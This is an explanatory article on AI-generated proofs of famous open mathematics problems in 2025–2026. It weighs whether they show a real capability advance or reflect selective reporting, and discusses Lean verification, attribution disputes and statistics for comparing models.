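# Do AI solutions to open problems show a real advance in capability, or hype and selective memory?

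## Open problems, AI attempts at them, and what is being claimed

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to a request. In the summer of 2025, the best models could solve the problems set for gifted teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026, they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years, and had settled several other famous questions. The results are correct, but people disagree about how much they show about the models, because companies announce successes and seldom list failures, hardly anyone tried older models on the same problems, and people don't reliably remember what those older models could do.

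### What makes a problem open

An open problem is a question to which mathematicians know of no answer, even after searching the literature. The search is trivial for the Riemann hypothesis, because every number theorist would have heard of a proof, but most open problems are far more obscure. Thomas Bloom's website, Erdős Problems, collects questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On 17 October 2026 it held 1,221 problems. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 as resolved and 645 as unresolved.

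Under each open entry, Bloom prints a disclaimer saying that the label reflects his current belief and that there may be a published solution he hasn't seen. Earlier results are often hard to trace. Erdős credited one construction to a colleague named Sándor without giving a reference, and elsewhere he mentioned an unpublished proof by Haight. Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that a model had solved a batch of Erdős problems. According to Live in the Future, Bloom pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature to problems that his list still marked as open. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is different from proving something new.

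### How an attempt runs

An attempt starts with a prompt, which states the problem and describes what would count as solving it. Some prompts also repeat their instructions to press the model. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, quotes one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to look for weaknesses in cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The model then reasons in writing, often at great length, trying approaches and abandoning them. The computing it uses at this stage is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computing used to train it. A company can increase test-time compute by letting the model write for longer or by running many copies. Many attempts also use a harness, which is software that splits up the task, calls the model many times and checks its work. The attempt ends with a candidate proof, which may be wrong.

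*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces OpenAI's description of how it produced ten results announced around 1 August 2026. According to OpenAI, an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, found the arguments for no more than about $2,000 a problem. People prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its own thinking.

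One of the ten concerned quantum parallel repetition, roughly the question of how fast the odds of winning a game fall when players who share entangled particles play many copies of it at once. The proof continues from an earlier paper by Henry Yuen. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found the narration interesting but opaque, because it goes from the problem straight to an intuition about which mathematical object to use, and then to calculations that conclude the object works.

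A person or a computer then has to check the candidate. Traditionally, specialists read it line by line, which can take years for a long proof. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, it was formally verified only in November 2026.

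### What Lean guarantees, and what people must still check

Formal verification here means checking a proof by computer in Lean, a programming language. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) dates Lean to 2013. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Users can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", so a separate command lists every axiom on which the theorem depends. A finished proof should need only Lean's three standard axioms.

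Until the summer of 2026, translating research mathematics into Lean was so laborious that few people did it. Quanta Magazine reports that in early September a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and that by 9 November the company could do the same job in 30 hours.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code designed to trick the user, and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only the permitted axioms. On its strictest setting, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels,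 in case one of them has a bug.

Software cannot confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, so a person who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and its definitions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write down something complicated, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove it, even though it is a different statement. One can even redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial result looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, have already checked its versions of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem, so much of this work is done for the most famous problems. Obscure problems can be harder because their original wording may be loose. For example, Erdős once asked how long a certain number-picking game could last but did not say which player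 moves first, which may change the answer, so anyone who formalizes the question has to decide what he meant.

Because of this care, nobody needs to read the proof itself to trust it. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill 250,000 pages, and mathematicians are still trying to understand it, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

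### Chronology, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 2025: A general-purpose OpenAI model reaches the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42.
- February 2026: Mathematicians run the first batch of First Proof, a test made of research questions whose answers they have not yet published. OpenAI is among those who submit solutions.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces that one of its models has disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
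- Around 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes its ten results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to 1 September.
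- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 372 results at once, about a third of them with formal proofs.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. It passed the Lean organizations' checks by the next day, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, relates.
- 24 November 2026: OpenAI releases a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.
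- 4 December 2026: Six papers by an internal OpenAI model disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

Smaller results came in between. For example, the dated history kept by Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, lists a September result in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped lower a bound on the gaps between primes to 186. Several of the headline results came from unreleased frontier models (the most capable at a given date), so outsiders could not rerun the attempts when the news broke.

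### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By dividing larger matrices into blocks and applying the method repeatedly, he reduced the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of arithmetic operations can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2 because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

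Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by roughly 2^ω, which is 8 for the schoolbook method and 7 for Strassen's. Decades of refinement had lowered ω to about 2.371, which makes the factor just under 5.2. If ω were 2, the factor would be 4.

OpenAI first proved an upper bound, showing in a preprint of 2 October that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. The 13-page proof uses polynomial multiplication and a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s. It shows that fast algorithms exist without producing one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October release, notes that it gives no matrix size at which the method would be worth using. Human mathematicians analysed and extended the proof within weeks. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, supplied an algorithm on 27 October, and three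 days later Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a self-contained constructive proof. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, presented a version that holds over every field (a number system with the usual four operations). *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) established that the ingredients of this proof cannot give a bound below 9/4.

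That still left open whether a quite different method could do better. The 111-page paper of 24 November ruled that out. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines its argument by contradiction. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words on a list are different. A companion theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and repeated shrinking would take them below it. So no such algorithm exists, and ω equals 9/4 over every field.

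The Lean statement is slightly narrower than the paper's. It covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division and gives an explicit minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every size n from 2 upwards. The difference hardly matters for the exponent ω, because Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division leaves ω unchanged over infinite fields. The theorem will not change everyday computing, because it concerns growth rates for enormous matrices.

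### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. A stricter standard also requires the matching to be smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. It matches the number line to itself continuously in both directions, but it fails the stricter standard because the graph of its inverse, the cube root, is vertical at zero. That failure doesn't show that the spaces differ, because leaving every point in place matches the number line to itself smoothly. Showing that two spaces differ by the stricter standard requires ruling out every possible smooth matching.

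The four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. The smooth conjecture is that any space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the question in 1982. The December papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. They rely on invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same, so a single disagreement proves that no smooth match exists.

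There are two routes to the result. The lead paper takes its invariant from Khovanov homology, a theory that grew out of the study of knots, and the Lean proof uses a count of "monopoles", solutions to certain equations from physics. Kim Morrison helped devise the constructions behind the Khovanov route. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, noted that this route has no Lean proof yet, joked that it might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to have their own AIs formalize it. The disproof doesn't depend on that work, because a single exotic sphere refutes the conjecture and the monopole route provides one. The Lean theorem does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

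### Four claims in one headline

A report that AI has solved a famous problem can include four claims: that the result is correct, that the model found it without help, that the model is better than its predecessor, and that the improvement extends beyond mathematics. Correctness is largely settled, but the other three claims are disputed, and checking the proof in Lean does not help settle them.

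There is some doubt about the correctness of the results that lack Lean proofs. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after a sign error was found.

Whether a model worked unaided depends on what counts as aid. People choose the problem, write the prompt and sometimes select the answer. OpenAI said that for some First Proof problems it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. A model can also get help from earlier mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt describing the unit distance result as "produced autonomously by an AI". Melanie Wood, another mathematician, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the literature held very similar ideas, which the proof did not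 credit. The dispute over Navier–Stokes is sharper. Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this.

To show that a new model is better than the last, one needs a record of how earlier models or people did on the same problem under the same conditions. One also needs to know how many problems the model was given, including those it failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can work out a success rate, whether as a share of problems or of attempts. Neither was available in August. Mowshowitz wrote that the size of Astra's jump over existing models was unknown, and Willison observed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without reaching a solution. Wood had no doubt by the time of the unit distance result that something had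 changed, and called it "quite a different world" from the previous December.

The claim about abilities beyond mathematics is the largest and has the least direct support. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered after the Riemann proof whether superintelligence had begun. Yates is only slightly more measured. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest thing the human mind does. But a machine can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, and few other kinds of work offer a model a comparable check.

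## Three views of what the solved problems show

Most of the positions in this dispute took shape in the week after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released its 372 results and mathematicians in many fields found their own problems on the list. Some concluded that the advance was enormous. Others objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to judge it. A third view is that the models have improved a great deal, but observers misjudge how much and at what. People had been forming this view since the winter, as AI solved one Erdős problem after another.

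### The case that the advance is real and large

In *The Mathocalypse*, published on 7 October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her.

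Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns optimization problems that no known method solves exactly in a reasonable time. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of such links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving the problem exactly, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean certificate.

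The main argument is that an open problem is a harder test than any exam. The person who writes an exam question knows the answer and expects a good candidate to find it within hours. That is why, as Quanta Magazine noted in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), success at the Mathematical Olympiad did not necessarily mean that models would make important strides in research. There is no guarantee that anyone can solve an open problem. Experts have tried the obvious approaches and many others, sometimes for decades, and a model can't recall a solution that nobody has written down.

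The results also came from many fields. Aaronson's list includes a proof that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory. It also includes a way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Two results contradicted what most experts believed, so a model could not have reached them by repeating expert opinion. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, roughly, whether every operation on a quantum computer becomes easy with the right look-up table. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the model proved that it is yes. Mathematicians had also generally believed the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May.

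Other mathematicians described similar experiences in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed responses on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory (the study of symmetry), looked at the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had expected this to happen, but about a year later than it did. Some people were still saying that the problems solved in their own areas were not so important, but Wu felt already past that stage.

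One result in number theory drew especially strong reactions. The spacing of the prime numbers depends on the zeros of a function called zeta, which are the points where it equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in an infinitely tall strip of the plane, between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. As Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver that gets narrower and narrower. The model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

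Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered this result "complete science fiction". In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a human who proved it would win "an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, wrote that no one had imagined proving it without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later.

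Aaronson thinks many sceptics keep raising the standard AI must meet. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), posted on 15 September after the Navier–Stokes result, he describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it did most recently, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will be impressed when it does the next thing. His own test is whether, if someone had sent the news of those few weeks back twenty years, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of an AI "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He answers yes, and he thinks it would be dishonest to change the criterion now.

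Aaronson's own earlier judgment makes the change easier to see. In September 2025 he wrote that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof after several wrong attempts (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought then that AI could get an expert unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". By November 2026 a startup, Physical Superintelligence, had announced a proof of a quantum computing conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis formulated in 2009. Quanta Magazine reports that Aaronson had mixed feelings about it.

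Aaronson conceded on 7 October that people had understood almost none of the new proofs, and two days later that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He expects uses to follow once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas.

The argument from speed has a weakness, though. Solutions appeared in so many fields at once partly because one company had given one model about 4,000 problems and published the results on a single evening. The results are good evidence of the model's range but much weaker evidence of how quickly the ability grew, because an older model might have solved some of the same problems if anyone had tried it on them.

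### The case that the claims outrun the evidence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded on the same day as Aaronson. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), which he says he wrote hastily before a flight, he objects to how little OpenAI said about the proofs, though he does not dispute them. OpenAI's report referred to the "same procedure" and to an unreleased model, a description Marcus thought would never pass peer review. Outsiders did not know the system's architecture, what the company had trained it on, or how often it failed. They also did not know whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it, or went back and forth with Lean many times.

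These details matter because two very different systems could have produced the same papers. Marcus allows that the model may be a real step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, but says it may instead be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data", with no generality at all. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. A company could have a model write vast numbers of attempted proofs, check each one with Lean, and train the model on those that pass. No person has to grade anything, so the company can repeat the cycle as often as its budget allows. The model would become very good at proofs, but no program can grade a legal argument or a business plan in the same way, so the improvement might not extend beyond mathematics.

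Marcus overstated things a little when he wrote that "we can tell almost nothing" from the initial report. OpenAI had said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It had also said that a single AI agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents. But one agent can go through many rounds of drafting and checking, so Marcus's question about the process still applies. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with a condensed account of the model's attempts at each. Leech and colleagues, who find the overall results "insanely impressive",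 also complain about this limited release.

One can share the objection without doubting the mathematics. Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that he cared a lot about more than a dozen of the problems on the list. He also wrote that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed, and that any serious scientific discussion of its tools requires this information. Willison had made a similar complaint in August about the ten Astra results.

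Outsiders cannot fill the gap with their own tests either, because they cannot use the model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but refused this request, saying that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for science.

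Other critics attack the company's motives. The physicist Rikab Gambhir, in the satirical *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), described the release as a list of obscure, barely readable facts and "a marketing gimmick" ahead of a share sale. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), called it a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and noted that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson thinks anyone, even a hated corporation, may try to solve a mathematical problem.

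Aaronson has the stronger argument in that exchange, because a company's reasons for publishing a proof do not affect whether its model found it. Those reasons also influence what the company leaves out, so outsiders should not assume that the published results are typical.

But missing information does not show that the advance is small, and Marcus himself left both possibilities open. The Riemann proof in November came from a rival company's model, which is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI alone had found a narrow trick. His question about generality remains open, since both companies could have trained their models on proofs that Lean had checked.

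### Terence Tao's statements

Marcus published his remarks together with a statement by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whom people on every side of the dispute cite. Three days later, on 10 October, Tao posted his own account, *Math 2.0* (2026), with the slides of a public lecture he had given the evening before. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it significantly because of recent events. He attributes the current state of mathematics to "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". He would like AI tools to sustain the community of mathematicians instead, and to preserve the role of mathematical understanding in applying mathematics to the real world.

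Tao is criticizing what companies use the models for, and his criticism does not rest on doubts about what the models can do. On 11 September he and 24 other Fields medallists had issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It grants that language models' abilities have "improved dramatically" within months, and that the models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. The signatories then argue that using such problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which others would study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that companies may pursue solutions at the expense of understanding.

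Solving a famous problem was a good proxy for insight because people could not solve it without gaining some. If a model finds a proof that nobody yet understands, it has solved the problem, but mathematicians may not have learned what they hoped to learn from the solution.

Tao's estimate of what the models can do has risen. Marcus recounts in *Two dire warnings* (2026) that in autumn 2024 Tao was sceptical of o1, then a new OpenAI model, but optimistic about people and machines working together. In January 2026 Tao said that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he warned against reading too much into this and guessed that only one to two percent of open problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. Eight months later he signed the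 declaration about major problems in many fields. His blog also carries other people's opinions, including Gambhir's satire and the association's statement, which are not necessarily his own.

### The case that people misread the size and kind of the advance

No single person has made this whole case, but people have made parts of it, often while praising the results. The case starts from the fact that the first problems AI solved were not a random sample. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* examined why AI had done so well on Erdős's problems. Most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and graph theory (the study of networks), which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. They also vary widely in difficulty, so a model of uneven ability will be able to solve some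 of them.

Many of them had also received little attention. Erdős scattered his questions over more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had collected them in one place until Thomas Bloom started his website in 2023. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the main wave of AI attempts, 111 problems on Bloom's site went from open to solved. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and people had only to find or check the proof. This suggests that a fair number of the remaining problems only needed someone to look at them properly. Tao said in January that many of the Erdős problems had never been studied systematically. In March, according to OpenAI's summary of the conversation, he and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed AI's usefulness for "long-tail" problems, the many minor questions that specialists seldom get round to.

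Bloom had worked out the most sensible reading of questions that Erdős had left vague, and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine that AI companies realized they could use the site's list as a benchmark. A Google DeepMind team narrowed the list to 353 problems that people had already written in formal logic, and its agent solved nine of them.

Some of the early successes also came from more people making repeated attempts, which chatbots let them do with little effort. Liam Price, who left college before finishing and says he cannot verify the proofs himself, asked a chatbot for a solution and gave it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check. He repeated this until the answer looked workable. His friend Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway if they told it the problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. By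 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. Bloom was surprised that hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new results, despite the large companies' interest.

The other advantage is breadth. A specialist knows one literature very well and the neighbouring ones patchily, while a language model has read from all of them. Yuen wrote that specialists in two other areas of mathematics probably knew, collectively, the techniques used in the proof that went beyond his own paper. The unit distance proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. After Price and Barreto solved Problem 728, the mathematician Carl Pomerance showed that the methods in one of his earlier papers would also solve it. Tao pointed out that the AI solution was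 still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording had allowed trivial answers.

The same evidence can support a much more generous reading. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, though one could conclude that the model just borrowed his idea. He also recalled the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks each, which they reuse again and again. If human creativity often consists of using a known technique where nobody expected it, then only combining known ideas does not set the model apart from people.

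Some of the proofs seem to contain more than that. Moshkovitz texted her husband that the Unique Games proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and compared it to the work of aliens. Codes are mathematical objects central to such arguments. The proof of the empty quarter-strip is harder to classify. It includes a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

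OpenAI's writing makes these judgments harder than necessary. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps required new ideas and which were already well known, and that OpenAI neglected proper attribution. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper often irrelevant and confusing. Nobody can say how many of the 372 results depend on new ideas until specialists have separated the new steps from the known ones themselves.

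The October release weakened the argument about well-suited problems. The main questions of group theory are not neglected, and they lie outside Erdős's favourite fields. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, though a program that searches at length without original ideas might be expected to do best at those, since a single example is enough to refute a general statement. The argument accounts for the winter and spring solutions much better than the autumn ones. The part about breadth has held up better, because wide reading helps in every field with a large literature.

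### Where the views part

These positions differ on six questions. Few of the people involved have explicitly predicted the answers, but each position suggests what they would be.

| Question | If the advance is large | If the claims outrun the evidence | If people misread its size and kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with older models: would they have solved the same problems, given the same prompts and computing? | Seldom | More often than the announcements suggest | Often for neglected problems, seldom for famous ones |
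| Unreported failures: what would a full list show? | Many failures, but fewer with each new model | A small share of problems solved, from a favourable selection | Failures mostly where the literature offers few useful tools |
| Credit: how much came from people and earlier work? | Little beyond the choice of problem and a prompt | More than the companies reported | Most of the ingredients, though the model combined them |
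| Systematic tests: how do successive models score on new problems that outsiders set? | Each does much better than the last | The gains are smaller than the headlines imply | The gains are large on some kinds of problem and small on others |
| Memory: what do people get wrong about the past? | They forget how recently they thought this impossible | They remember older models as weaker than they were | They remember silly mistakes and forget what older models did well |
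| Breadth: does the ability carry over to other work? | Yes, to much of it | Mainly to work that a machine can check | Mainly to work that rewards wide reading and persistence |

People sometimes misunderstand each other on the first question because they measure progress from different starting points. Aaronson compares the models of 2026 with what he expected in 2006. If someone showed that a model from the spring could have solved half of the October problems, his conclusion would still hold, because the advance would only have come a few months earlier. But the same finding would seriously weaken a claim that the newest model is far more capable than the one before it.

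The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Wu had tried many times to settle one of the October problems with ChatGPT and failed, then saw that OpenAI's model had done it. The problem asks whether Thompson's group F has a property called amenability, and the answer is no. Wu guessed that the failures might have been due to too few tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as well as to an older model, so this may not be a direct comparison between the two models.

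Each side suspects the other of selective memory. Mowshowitz recalled in August that mathematics used to be strangely hard for language models and that people used to gloat about it. Statements written at the time are a better guide than recollections because hindsight cannot have altered them. Aaronson's judgment of September 2025 and Tao's estimate of January 2026 are expert impressions rather than measurements, but both describe models far weaker than the one behind the October release.

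## Comparing a new model with older ones on a famous problem

Wu's failed attempts on Thompson's group with ChatGPT are close to a reference case, meaning a record of comparable earlier attempts at the same problem. Few famous problems have even that much, partly because people rarely write up failed attempts. Earlier attempts may also have used far less computing, as Wu suspected. About two months after announcing the unit distance result, OpenAI discussed models that can work autonomously for long periods, and wrote that it had designed the model behind that result to work autonomously. Ten minutes with an older chatbot is a much weaker attempt.

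Once a solution is published, it turns up in search results and eventually in training data, so a model that produces the proof may just be recalling it. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Bill Gasarch says he would have liked to see whether OpenAI's model could prove a celebrated 2011 theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a close relative of the unit distance problem. That test would no longer work, because the model could have seen their proof. Older models can still be tested on a solved problem if their training ended before the solution appeared and they have no web access, but someone must still have those models and be willing to run the test.

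### How little a few failures show

Suppose an older model has the same chance p of solving a problem on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails m times in a row is (1 − p)^m. A long run of failures is unlikely if p is large, so it is evidence that p is small. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The highest p not ruled out, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies (1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

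| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

One failure therefore rules out almost nothing. Even after twenty, the model might still solve the problem about one time in seven.

Suppose a new model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 50 percent, and the same kind of reasoning puts the true rate above about 30 percent. If the older model failed all 20 of its attempts, its rate is at most about 14 percent, and the new model is clearly better. If the two were equally good, all ten successes would come from the new model by chance only about once in 4,600 times.

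But suppose the older model had only one attempt, and failed. Together with the new model's 20 attempts, that makes 10 successes and 11 failures. If the models were equally good, the older model's single attempt would be one of the failures 11 times out of 21, so the result would be unsurprising even if nothing had improved. The older model would have to fail six times out of six before the probability of such a result by luck fell below 5 percent.

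Company announcements usually disclose even less, reporting that at least one attempt succeeded but not how many were made. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92 percent of the time, but will fail 95 percent of the time if tried only once. So a company could report that its new model solved a problem the old one couldn't, even if the two models were identical, because the new one was given more attempts.

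The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a prompt discourages the model, all twenty attempts may fail for that reason, and the bound then reflects the prompt as much as the model. Choosing a problem because the new model solved it also biases the comparison, and this bias is part of the wider question of how companies select what they publish.

### The unit distance problem

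In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more by shrinking the grid so that some diagonal moves also span exactly one unit. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains this using a grid with spacing 1/5. Moving five steps right spans one unit, and so does moving three steps right and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point in the middle of this grid has 12 neighbours one unit away, compared with four in the ordinary grid.

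With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proved upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much larger, so the conjecture could have been false. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

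OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture with a more elaborate grid. Each point of Erdős's grid can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from richer systems. Each of those numbers needs many coordinates, so they form a grid in a high-dimensional space, which can be thought of as many planes combined. Certain steps on this grid have length exactly one in every plane. Flattening all the grid points in a bounded region onto one of the planes therefore puts any two points separated by such a step exactly one unit apart.

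The difficulty is finding enough of these special steps, because their number has to grow exponentially with the dimension, as the number of points does. This requires number systems of higher and higher dimension in which the grid does not thin out too fast. Algebraic number theory already had them, thanks to work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s. With these systems, the number of unit distances is at least n^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ above zero, and any such δ is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. The model's proof gave no value for δ. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians obtained about 6 × 10^−38 from a simplified argument. One of them, Will Sawin, raised it to about 0.014.

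According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The prompt did not give away the answer, since it asked the model to prove or disprove the conjecture, as a commenter on Computational Complexity pointed out. But "one shot" describes the attempt that worked, and there may have been others that failed.

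### Why people had missed it

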